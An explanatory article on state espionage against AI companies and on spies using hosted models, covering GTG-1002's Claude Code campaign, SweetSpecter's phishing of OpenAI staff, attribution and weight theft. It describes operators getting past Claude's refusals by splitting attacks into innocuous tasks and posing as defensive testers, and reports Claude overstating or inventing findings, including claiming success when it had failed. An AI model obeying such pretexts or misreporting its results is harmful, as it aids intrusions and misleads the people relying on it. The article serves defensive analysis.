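# State-directed espionage against AI developers and on their platforms

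## What foreign intelligence services want from AI companies

State-directed espionage against AI developers is spying by governments, or by people who work for them, on companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. The same governments also use these companies' products, as customers, to spy on other people. The two activities call for different defences and leave different evidence.

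Foreign intelligence services can use an AI company's product to spy on other organisations. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. GTG is the company's prefix for groups that misuse AI.

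An early public case of espionage against an AI developer came in March 2024, when the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported.

### What a developer can see of its customers

The maker of an ordinary program that a spy installs on his own computer normally learns little about what he does with it, but ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their developers own or rent. The developer therefore has the text of every request and answer, tied to an account, a time and a network address, for as long as it keeps its logs. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, and its staff could write a summary of what each account had been used for.

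Users also tell chatbots things they hide elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three accounts in Iran, where the company blocks access. The users got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but repeatedly told the model their locations, institutions and job roles.

The record of these operations is incomplete. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and the firms that serve them for a month using only stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners. Proxy networks, which resell access and relay the traffic, make it similarly hard to tell whose requests are whose. An AI company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its model. A China-based actor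 who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria collected messages from more than a hundred WhatsApp groups on separate equipment and brought them to Claude only for analysis. In another case, Anthropic saw a user ghostwrite testimony for the UN Human Rights Council but could not establish whether it ever reached the council.

When a model runs on machines its developer doesn't control, the developer has no record of its use and no account to ban. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can run it on their own machines. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama and the Chinese firm DeepSeek does with R1. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, says that publishing weights makes use harder to monitor, that users can remove the safeguards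 by further training, and that nobody can recall a copy once it is out.

A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, illustrates the difference between using a hosted model and running an open-weight one. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps with little human input) ran the attack from end to end. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to study but could not tell which model drove the agent. It might have been a hosted model whose user had got past the safeguards, or an open-weight model with none. Only a host could have settled the question from its own logs. Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with a commercial hosted model, but that model's safeguards blocked the queries, so the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers. This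 kept the attack data in-house, and a spy running a downloaded model has the same privacy.

Intelligence services use hosted models mostly because the best ones are more capable than open models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) compares the two on cyber tasks and finds that the gap is narrowing. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 32 per cent on a test of writing working attacks against recent flaws in a browser component. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24 per cent, and the leading closed models remained well ahead. A service that chooses an open model for secrecy still gives up some capability, but less than before. If the gap keeps narrowing, developers will be able to catch a shrinking share of AI-assisted espionage on their own platforms. A service that stole the weights of a leading closed model would have its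 full capability and could use it in secret.

### What there is to take, and how

Model weights are the top target partly because they would give a thief many of a model's abilities without the expense of training it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that training the strongest models takes billions of dollars, specialist staff and enormous computing infrastructure. Running a stolen model still takes a lot of computing power, so the weights are most valuable to a state that already has it.

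Foreign intelligence services also want trade secrets, meaning the code and training methods that a rival could use to build its own model. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that these are easier to use than a chip maker's secrets. Someone who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware, while stolen AI code can be used quite soon.

Plans and unpublished findings matter too, and have lately become more valuable. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant, though not immediate, threat to encryption. ProtoThema connects the warning with intelligence services' long-standing practice of collecting encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. A service with such an archive would clearly want the details the companies are withholding.

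The logs of a popular chatbot, which record what customers type, could be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the chatbot's code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists users' inputs and the model's outputs, along with weights and training data, among the things a developer has to keep confidential. It also cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week.

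Developers also withhold some models or open them only to selected partners, and access to one of these is valuable in itself. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor's testing environment, took the keys it found there, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the group's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and that it tried more than a dozen ways in, all of which failed. The group wanted money, but a state could also use suppliers and outside testers to get around a developer's own defences, and it would have more patience.

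Banerjee and Aarne add tampering as another aim. An intruder could degrade a model, or train it to misbehave in response to a certain trigger, for instance by writing insecure code for one country's agencies. They argue, fairly, that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft. However, their real-world example is a lone security researcher who planted text where DeepSeek's training would pick it up, and their story of Chinese agents corrupting a coding model is explicitly hypothetical.

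The routes in are mostly older than AI:

- Hacking into the company's network, or into a supplier's.
- Phishing, a deceptive message that gets an employee to open a malicious file or give up a password.
- Recruiting an employee, or getting one's own person hired. Axios mentions both spies who pose as employees and employees whom an authoritarian home country pressures into spying.
- Bugging the premises, with a recorder in a meeting room for example.
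- Mass querying: asking a hosted model an enormous number of questions through accounts that hide who is asking, and training another model on the answers.

Distillation is espionage both against a developer and on its platform, since the spy is a customer and the developer is the victim. It yields an imitation of the model, never the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing it on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A bug in a meeting room picks up plans and gossip. An insider with the right permissions can reach nearly everything, so companies worry about insiders out of proportion to the number of known cases. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that insider theft is hard to catch without a camera always trained on employees.

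### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

A year later that finding appears to hold. The newest evidence concerns the companies' defences rather than actual thefts. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, set out the scale, which runs from protection against amateurs at level one to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. A company at level three can probably hold off ordinary criminals, but not an advanced state service.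 The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

OpenAI replied that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection. Anthropic agreed that defence against states needs more investment and called it a matter of national security. *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"), from the Israeli news site ynet, adds that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. It also notes that the newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

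How much comfort is there in an empty record? Less than there would be for stolen gold. A thief copies weights and leaves the original where it was, so a company may never notice, and one that does notice may have reasons, or government instructions, to keep quiet. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing that the US could not protect its model weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, as the Select Committee Democrats recorded. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty people from industry, government and research what mattered most in AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. (Some of the co-authors sell security services to AI companies, which the paper discloses.)

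The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up nearly three terabytes at one byte each. To steal a model that size, someone would have to get all that data past the staff who monitor the network. A top-tier state could probably do it, but nobody has publicly shown that one has.

### Who is behind an operation, and how sure anyone is

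Intelligence services seldom do all their own work. State bodies run some operations themselves. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a local state security bureau in China that had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and then wrote a manual on how to do it. Contractors do other work, such as the consultant who used Claude to design a system for intercepting calls and messages on every mobile network in Mali for the country's security authorities. Private firms sell to governments, or build things they hope to sell to them. Individuals, including students and hacktivists, are the furthest from the state and may share a government's aims without ever having had an order from it.

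Links to a state are hard to prove from outside. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) notes that analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law requiring companies to assist state intelligence. The law is a good reason to fear that a firm could end up working for the state, but it is not evidence that a given firm did. Showing that a state benefited from an operation also doesn't prove that the state was behind it. Parts of a fake-news operation in Bangladesh suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no sign that any state had directed or paid for it. This is the reason for distinguishing state-directed operations, which a government body tasks or runs, from state-aligned ones, which serve a government's aims without proof of tasking.

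A skilled operation against dozens of targets once implied a team, a budget and usually a government. Anthropic's investigators now say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because a lone activist with stolen keys and a state espionage operator can both run campaigns that would have needed many specialists a year earlier.

Attribution, the judgement of who is responsible, rests on language, working habits, targets, slips in conversation, and matches with what others have published. Investigators give each attribution a confidence level based on the strength of the evidence, a practice they took from government intelligence analysis. High confidence means good information from several sources that point the same way, though the judgement can still be wrong. Medium, or moderate, confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks corroboration.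 Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or fits other explanations nearly as well.

A stated confidence level may apply to only part of an attribution. In the Syrian recruitment case, Anthropic stated without qualification that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. Its low confidence applied only to the narrower claim that the actor was a contractor for state security rather than an officer. The company linked the UN testimony to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, partly because a planning file named senior Emirati officials as its intended readers. For one group of hackers, it gave no confidence level and wrote only that its attribution was "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That wording is weaker than it sounds,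 because evidence can be consistent with several culprits.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this because most of the evidence is on the company's servers, but independent evidence occasionally turns up. Anthropic traced a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf to S2T, a commercial surveillance vendor. The capabilities Anthropic had seen closely matched those in an S2T brochure from a leak of Colombian military files, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had written about in 2023.

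## The first bans of state hackers, and the phishing of OpenAI staff (2024)

OpenAI began reporting publicly on hostile users on 14 February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) covers two groups from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The word "affiliated" leaves open whether a group was state-directed or only state-aligned.

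Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, supplied the leads. Its security staff already tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 that it classed as nation-state actors. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that these staff watched the servers and online identities that known groups used for hacking. They passed what they learned about the groups' use of AI to OpenAI, whose investigators looked for misuse on their own platform and closed the accounts involved.

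This method starts from hackers Microsoft already knows. A spy with a clean computer and a new email address would probably have gone unnoticed, so the five groups may not be typical. Microsoft described them as a sample of what it had seen.

Neither company published the evidence linking particular accounts to particular groups, gave a confidence level, or printed a response from any of the four governments. Readers had to rely on Microsoft's experience with these groups, though other researchers also tracked all five under other names. Forest Blizzard, for example, is better known as Fancy Bear or APT28.

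### What the five groups asked for

The second word in each of Microsoft's code names stands for a country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea.

| Group | Whom Microsoft ties it to | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence (GRU Unit 26165) | Satellite communication, radar imaging, help with short programs |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Experts and organisations working on defence in Asia, known software flaws, drafts for phishing |
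| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, with a probable connection to the Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails, app and web code, ways for malware to escape detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, debugging, text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translation of technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies, coding errors, ways to hide a running program |

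Some of these requests revealed what a group was working on. Microsoft thought Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar might relate to military operations in Ukraine, where the group had been active throughout the war. Emerald Sleet usually posed as a university or charity to get specialists on North Korea to reply with their views on foreign policy, so a list of those specialists gave it people to target. Crimson Sandstorm had a model write one email made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.

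Throughout 2023, Salmon Typhoon used language models much like a search engine, asking about foreign intelligence agencies, well-known individuals and other hacking groups. Microsoft believed the group was testing how useful the models were for gathering information. The group also asked for help with code that could have had a malicious purpose, and the model declined.

### How much the models helped

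OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public tools. It had found the same in an earlier test with outside security experts. Microsoft had seen no particularly new methods of attack and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. It believed hackers were treating AI as another productivity tool.

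Both companies sold AI and had reason to welcome this finding, but the requests they described support it. A competent hacker could have got most of the same help from a search engine, a translation program and a colleague. But the finding covers only the accounts the companies caught and the models of that time. Small improvements can also matter in phishing, which relies heavily on fluent messages in the victim's language. Microsoft singled out language help as attractive to groups that depend on deceiving people abroad.

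Both companies promised to keep publishing such findings. Microsoft also promised to tell other AI providers when it caught hackers using their services, and to give them the relevant data. It listed nine ways hackers use language models, such as researching targets and getting help with deceptive messages, and proposed adding them to ATT&CK, the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques. Later that year OpenAI used the list to sort the requests of a group that had attacked its staff.

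### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint warned of a phishing campaign against people who worked on AI in the United States. Its *Security Brief* reported fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. Neither the brief nor news coverage such as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) named the organisation. In October OpenAI identified itself as a target. It called the attackers SweetSpecter, the name other investigators already used for them.

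OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) and Proofpoint's brief together show how the emails worked:

1. The sender, using a free email account, posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Proofpoint noticed an interest in reaching "technical personnel".
2. The email carried a compressed file that supposedly described the user's problems.
3. An employee who opened the contents would have seen an ordinary document with a list of error messages from ChatGPT.
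4. In the background, hidden code would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. The attackers could then have run commands, recorded keystrokes, taken screenshots and copied files.

A complaint from a confused customer is a sensible disguise for an email to a company with so many customers. Proofpoint didn't consider the malware or the method technically sophisticated, but it called the campaign extremely targeted.

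OpenAI learned of the emails from what it called "a credible source", whose security team had seen SweetSpecter sending them. OpenAI's security staff contacted the employees who seemed to be targets and found that existing defences had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. SweetSpecter had also written to personal addresses, which a company's mail filters don't normally cover. OpenAI counted those attempts as failures too, but didn't explain what had stopped them.

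OpenAI did not say who tipped it off about the phishing campaign, as The Washington Times (2024) pointed out. Proofpoint is the obvious guess, since it saw the campaign that month and OpenAI credits it for a picture of one of the emails. But the tip could have come from elsewhere, since Proofpoint thanked a security team at Yahoo for its help with the investigation.

OpenAI's investigators studied the infrastructure behind the emails (the computers and network addresses from which a campaign runs) and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure. Many of the requests from these accounts would have looked harmless on their own, such as questions about flaws in common programs and how people build tools that scan the internet. Others were harder to excuse, including requests for help finding ways into the systems of a prominent car manufacturer. The users also asked which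 subjects would interest government employees and what to call an attachment so that filters would let it through. None of the requests that OpenAI listed concerned the emails to its own staff. The company used ChatGPT to translate and sort the conversations, and banned the accounts.

SweetSpecter was using OpenAI's chatbot while also attacking the company, and it lost its accounts because of the attack. A group that used separate infrastructure for phishing and for the chatbot would have been much harder to connect to both.

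There is decent evidence that the phishing had a Chinese origin, but little that a government ordered it. Cisco's security research group, Talos, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023 and judged with high confidence that it was a customised version of Gh0st RAT, a program that a Chinese group wrote and that Chinese hackers have used since at least 2008. Its writers released the source code that year, so anyone could have adapted it. Talos also found that the hackers had targeted Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, which Chinese intelligence could plausibly want to spy on. Proofpoint confirmed traces of the Chinese language in earlier campaigns but offered no stronger evidence.

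Proofpoint thought the attackers were probably after unpublished information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign with high confidence to a specific state objective. It noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to restrict China's access to AI. The report is unlikely to have prompted the campaign, because Proofpoint first recorded the malicious files that same day.

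OpenAI wrote that the accounts "likely" belonged to a "suspected China-based adversary", basing that judgement on its source's assessment. It did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered the attack, and it printed no reply from Beijing. Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that the disclosure had revived concerns about Chinese theft from top American AI companies. OpenAI understood that no American AI company had previously been publicly identified as a SweetSpecter target. Earlier reports described the group targeting political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

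### How threat reports became routine

The SweetSpecter case appeared in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), which reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year. Most of the case studies dealt with fake social media accounts and spam, and only three with hacking. One of the three covered CyberAv3ngers, a group that attacks the control equipment of water and energy plants and that public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. OpenAI found this group's accounts after a tip as well, and the group's questions showed interest in equipment that nobody had previously associated with it.

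After February 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) in May, the October collection, and three more collections in 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, gives the usually cited count of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. The count includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking, so it doesn't measure how many spies use ChatGPT.

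When companies publish reports regularly, one company's findings can give another a lead. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed some websites belonging to an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI used that report to find related ChatGPT accounts, which led it to an Instagram account that Meta then confirmed belonged to an Iranian campaign from 2021. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before. In 2025 OpenAI recognized an actor exposed in an Anthropic report as one it had banned a year earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) also describes China-based actors who appeared to use, or try to use, models from both OpenAI and another American developer.

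In 2026 OpenAI moved towards shorter reports on a single theme or case. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese influence campaigns. One was connected to a network of fake accounts on X that had probably also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to, and the posts attracted almost no attention. Reports on a Cambodian scam ring and a Russian front organisation followed in July and August. In October, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI described another Russian campaign and rated its impact five out of six, the highest rating it had yet given.

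Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and a much longer one in September 2026 that covered the nine months from December 2025. Google's threat intelligence group labels its reports by quarter. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on 16 November, ten weeks after the previous edition. Unlike the others, it covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's own Gemini. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims, so it can sometimes study an attack from the victim's side.

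### How the companies' judgement changed

In October 2025 OpenAI still found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities, and said attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. The following month Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that had run largely on Claude Code. By March 2026 Microsoft was reporting AI use at every stage of hacking, with people still making the key decisions, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*. In most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report, AI systems carried out the steps of the attack themselves while people mainly chose targets and checked results, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*. That month, however, Google had not yet seen anyone use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets,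 as Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported. By November its researchers had found a system that analysed and exploited software flaws with no human involved, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The companies' measures also differ. In its early reports OpenAI assessed whether AI let hackers do something they otherwise could not, whereas Anthropic now looks at how much faster, more widely and more deeply they can work. By the older measure, AI's effect might still be "limited". John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November 2026 that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but with much greater speed and scale.

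## The Chinese operation that ran on Claude Code (2025)

GTG-1002's operators chose the victims and left most of the hacking to Claude, whereas the hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in 2024 asked chatbots for help but did the hacking themselves. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November 2025 and believes this was the first documented case of a large cyberattack that ran mostly without people. Other security researchers doubted this claim almost at once, and Anthropic responded over the following weeks in interviews and in testimony to Congress.

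### Detection and targets

One of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged the operation in mid-September 2025, and human investigators took over. Both happened within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic's detection systems include classifiers, which automatically flag requests resembling known misuse. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies the dangers of its most advanced models, described the detection to Congress that December. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

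The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. It gave no breakdown by sector, but said the victims included major technology corporations and government agencies. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the company named none of the thirty.

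The hackers were customers who abused Claude Code, and they did not break into Anthropic. Some people misunderstood this at the time, and Graham corrected a congressman who thought the attackers might still be hiding inside Claude.

### How the operation worked

The operators built what Anthropic calls a framework, a program that sat between them and Claude. It divided an intrusion into technical jobs, gave each one to a separate copy of Claude, tracked each job's progress and combined the results. Claude reached other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Most of those tools were free programs that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group focused its own programming on connecting them.

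Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and falsely told it they were doing defensive testing for a security firm.

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
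| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and picked out valuable ones, such as databases | Read the summary before allowing the next step |
| 3. Breaking in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and wrote up the results | Approved the actual attack |
| 4. Collecting credentials | Gathered passwords and other means of logging in, and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed them and approved their use on sensitive systems |
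| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take away |
| 6. Documentation | Kept notes throughout | Used the notes to resume work or hand it over |

The fifth phase is the most specific to espionage, because an intelligence service that steals in bulk normally needs analysts to read the stolen data. At one technology company, Claude queried the databases, identified proprietary information and graded it by value. People were involved only at the end, to approve the final selection.

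Anthropic also saw signs that the operators gave other teams their access to victims' networks after the first round of collection. If so, banning the accounts alone would not have removed the spies from those networks.

Anthropic published timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an attack and exploring the system it had entered. The person in charge spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

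### What the 80 to 90 per cent figure measures

The most quoted claim from the case is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In its full report, Anthropic applies the figure to "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion rather than choosing targets and giving approvals. It puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's pace, number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish the calculation.

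There is good evidence that software was doing most of the hands-on work. At its peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested to Anthropic that it was analysing stolen material and not explaining things to a person. (The company's public summary at first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day.)

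Anthropic has been inconsistent about what the percentage is a percentage of. The full report refers to tactical work, and the public summary to the campaign as a whole. In his written testimony Graham referred to the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken testimony to work that humans previously had to do. These could give very different results. If every scan of a network counts as a task, a program that runs thousands of scans will have done nearly all the tasks, however much depended on a single human decision. The figure does not simply measure time either, since the human share of the time in the two worked examples is between about 1 and 14 per cent, mostly below the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic reports.

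The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the entire system. Anthropic's logs wouldn't show what the operators did away from Claude, such as checking a result by hand. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the work either, since failed attempts count as work.

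Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done anyway. Hackers had automated much of their work before language models existed. She also asked how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were.

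Anthropic's estimate of the labour saved is easier to interpret. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten, and Graham told Congress, as a "preliminary estimate", that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. States could already attack this many organisations without AI. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified beside Graham, recalled that the Chinese hackers who broke into Google in 2009 had attacked 25 companies. If Anthropic's estimate is right, an intelligence service can now run such a campaign with far fewer skilled people, or run many more campaigns with the people it has.

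### Invented findings

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. For example, Anthropic says Claude reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

Errors like these do more damage in a chain of steps than in a conversation. Each phase of the operation depended on the one before, so a false password or an imaginary weakness could waste hours of automated work. The operators had to check the results, which took up some of the time the automation had saved. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

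Klein said that after looking over a target, Claude sent the operator a list of what it had found and didn't start testing for weaknesses until the operator had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to do more. Anthropic estimated four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign.

Not all of these pauses were due to errors. An intelligence service might want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry even if its software never made a mistake, because getting caught has political consequences. Better models would reduce the need for checking, but wouldn't necessarily remove the approvals.

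### The evidence against China, and China's reply

Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but neither its full report nor its public summary explained why. Klein and Graham supplied some of the reasons later:

- The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, according to Klein. Graham referred to technical evidence from the network of relays that the group used to hide its connections to Claude.
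- The targets matched what Klein thought the Chinese Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, would want. Graham said they fitted known targets of the Chinese Communist Party.
- The operators worked from nine to six "like a standard bureaucrat", in Klein's words. They took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham mentioned lunch breaks too.

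Klein told CyberScoop that there was further evidence he couldn't reveal.

The working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and private contractors keep office hours as officials do. The holiday narrows down the possible countries somewhat. The infrastructure is potentially the best evidence, since other investigators could compare it with what they have seen, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

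None of this shows that a government body ordered the operation. On the public evidence, it would be safer to call the group state-aligned than state-directed. Others have used more cautious wording than "high confidence". MITRE describes a "likely China nexus" actor in its ATT&CK catalogue, and in September 2026 Anthropic itself called the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

Some researchers wondered why Chinese state hackers would use Claude at all. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI, The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that they would choose an American service whose owner watches for misuse when they could have built something in private. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be noticed,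 to show Washington what Beijing could do.

The group's behaviour doesn't fit that theory well, because a group that hoped to be caught would have had little reason to spread its work over many accounts, hide its connections and deceive the model. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group used an American model because American models were the best available. Later evidence suggests that Chinese hackers who have a domestic model may use Claude anyway. In June 2026 researchers at Hunt.io, a security company, found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing hackers' logs and victims' source code. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers used both Claude Code and a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and against financial firms on three continents. This discovery, which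 didn't depend on Anthropic's logs, doesn't confirm the GTG-1002 case, but it makes the choice of Claude look less strange.

The Chinese government rejected the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. Answering a question from Bloomberg, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that he wasn't familiar with the specifics and called the accusation groundless and without evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). He added that China opposes hacking, fights it in accordance with the law, and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". His denial was general, but Anthropic had published no specific evidence for him to answer.

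### The missing indicators

Security researchers objected most to the absence of indicators of compromise from Anthropic's report. These are traces of an attacker, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, and investigators usually include them when they publish an account of a break-in. Toby Murray (2025), of the University of Melbourne, notes in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that an organisation which finds the same traces in its own systems can infer that the same campaign hit it too. Without indicators, nobody could use Anthropic's report to make that check.

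Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A specialist who uses the name djnn complained that Anthropic hadn't said which tools the hackers used, what they took or how a security team might recognise an AI agent in its network. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic didn't answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

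Other companies had already published this kind of detail. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had released the previous month. Volexity's report gave indicators of compromise for hackers believed to have links to China, whom the firm confidently judged to be using language models.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to publish them. Graham confirmed that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Together with the warnings to affected organisations, this would have protected the recipients and the victims Anthropic knew about. It didn't help organisations that hadn't received the indicators and that the same hackers had attacked without using Claude. Beaumont thought little was lost in practice,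 since existing security products can probably detect the free tools the group used. The network addresses would still have been useful to anyone searching old records. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report included indicators for a Russian-linked operation.

Djnn also complained that Anthropic didn't match the hackers' methods to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, as such reports often do. MITRE's entry on the operation now does this for about two dozen techniques, one of which is obtaining access to an AI system. The entry draws on Anthropic's own account, so it doesn't independently confirm that the attacks happened as described.

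### Doubts about novelty and autonomy

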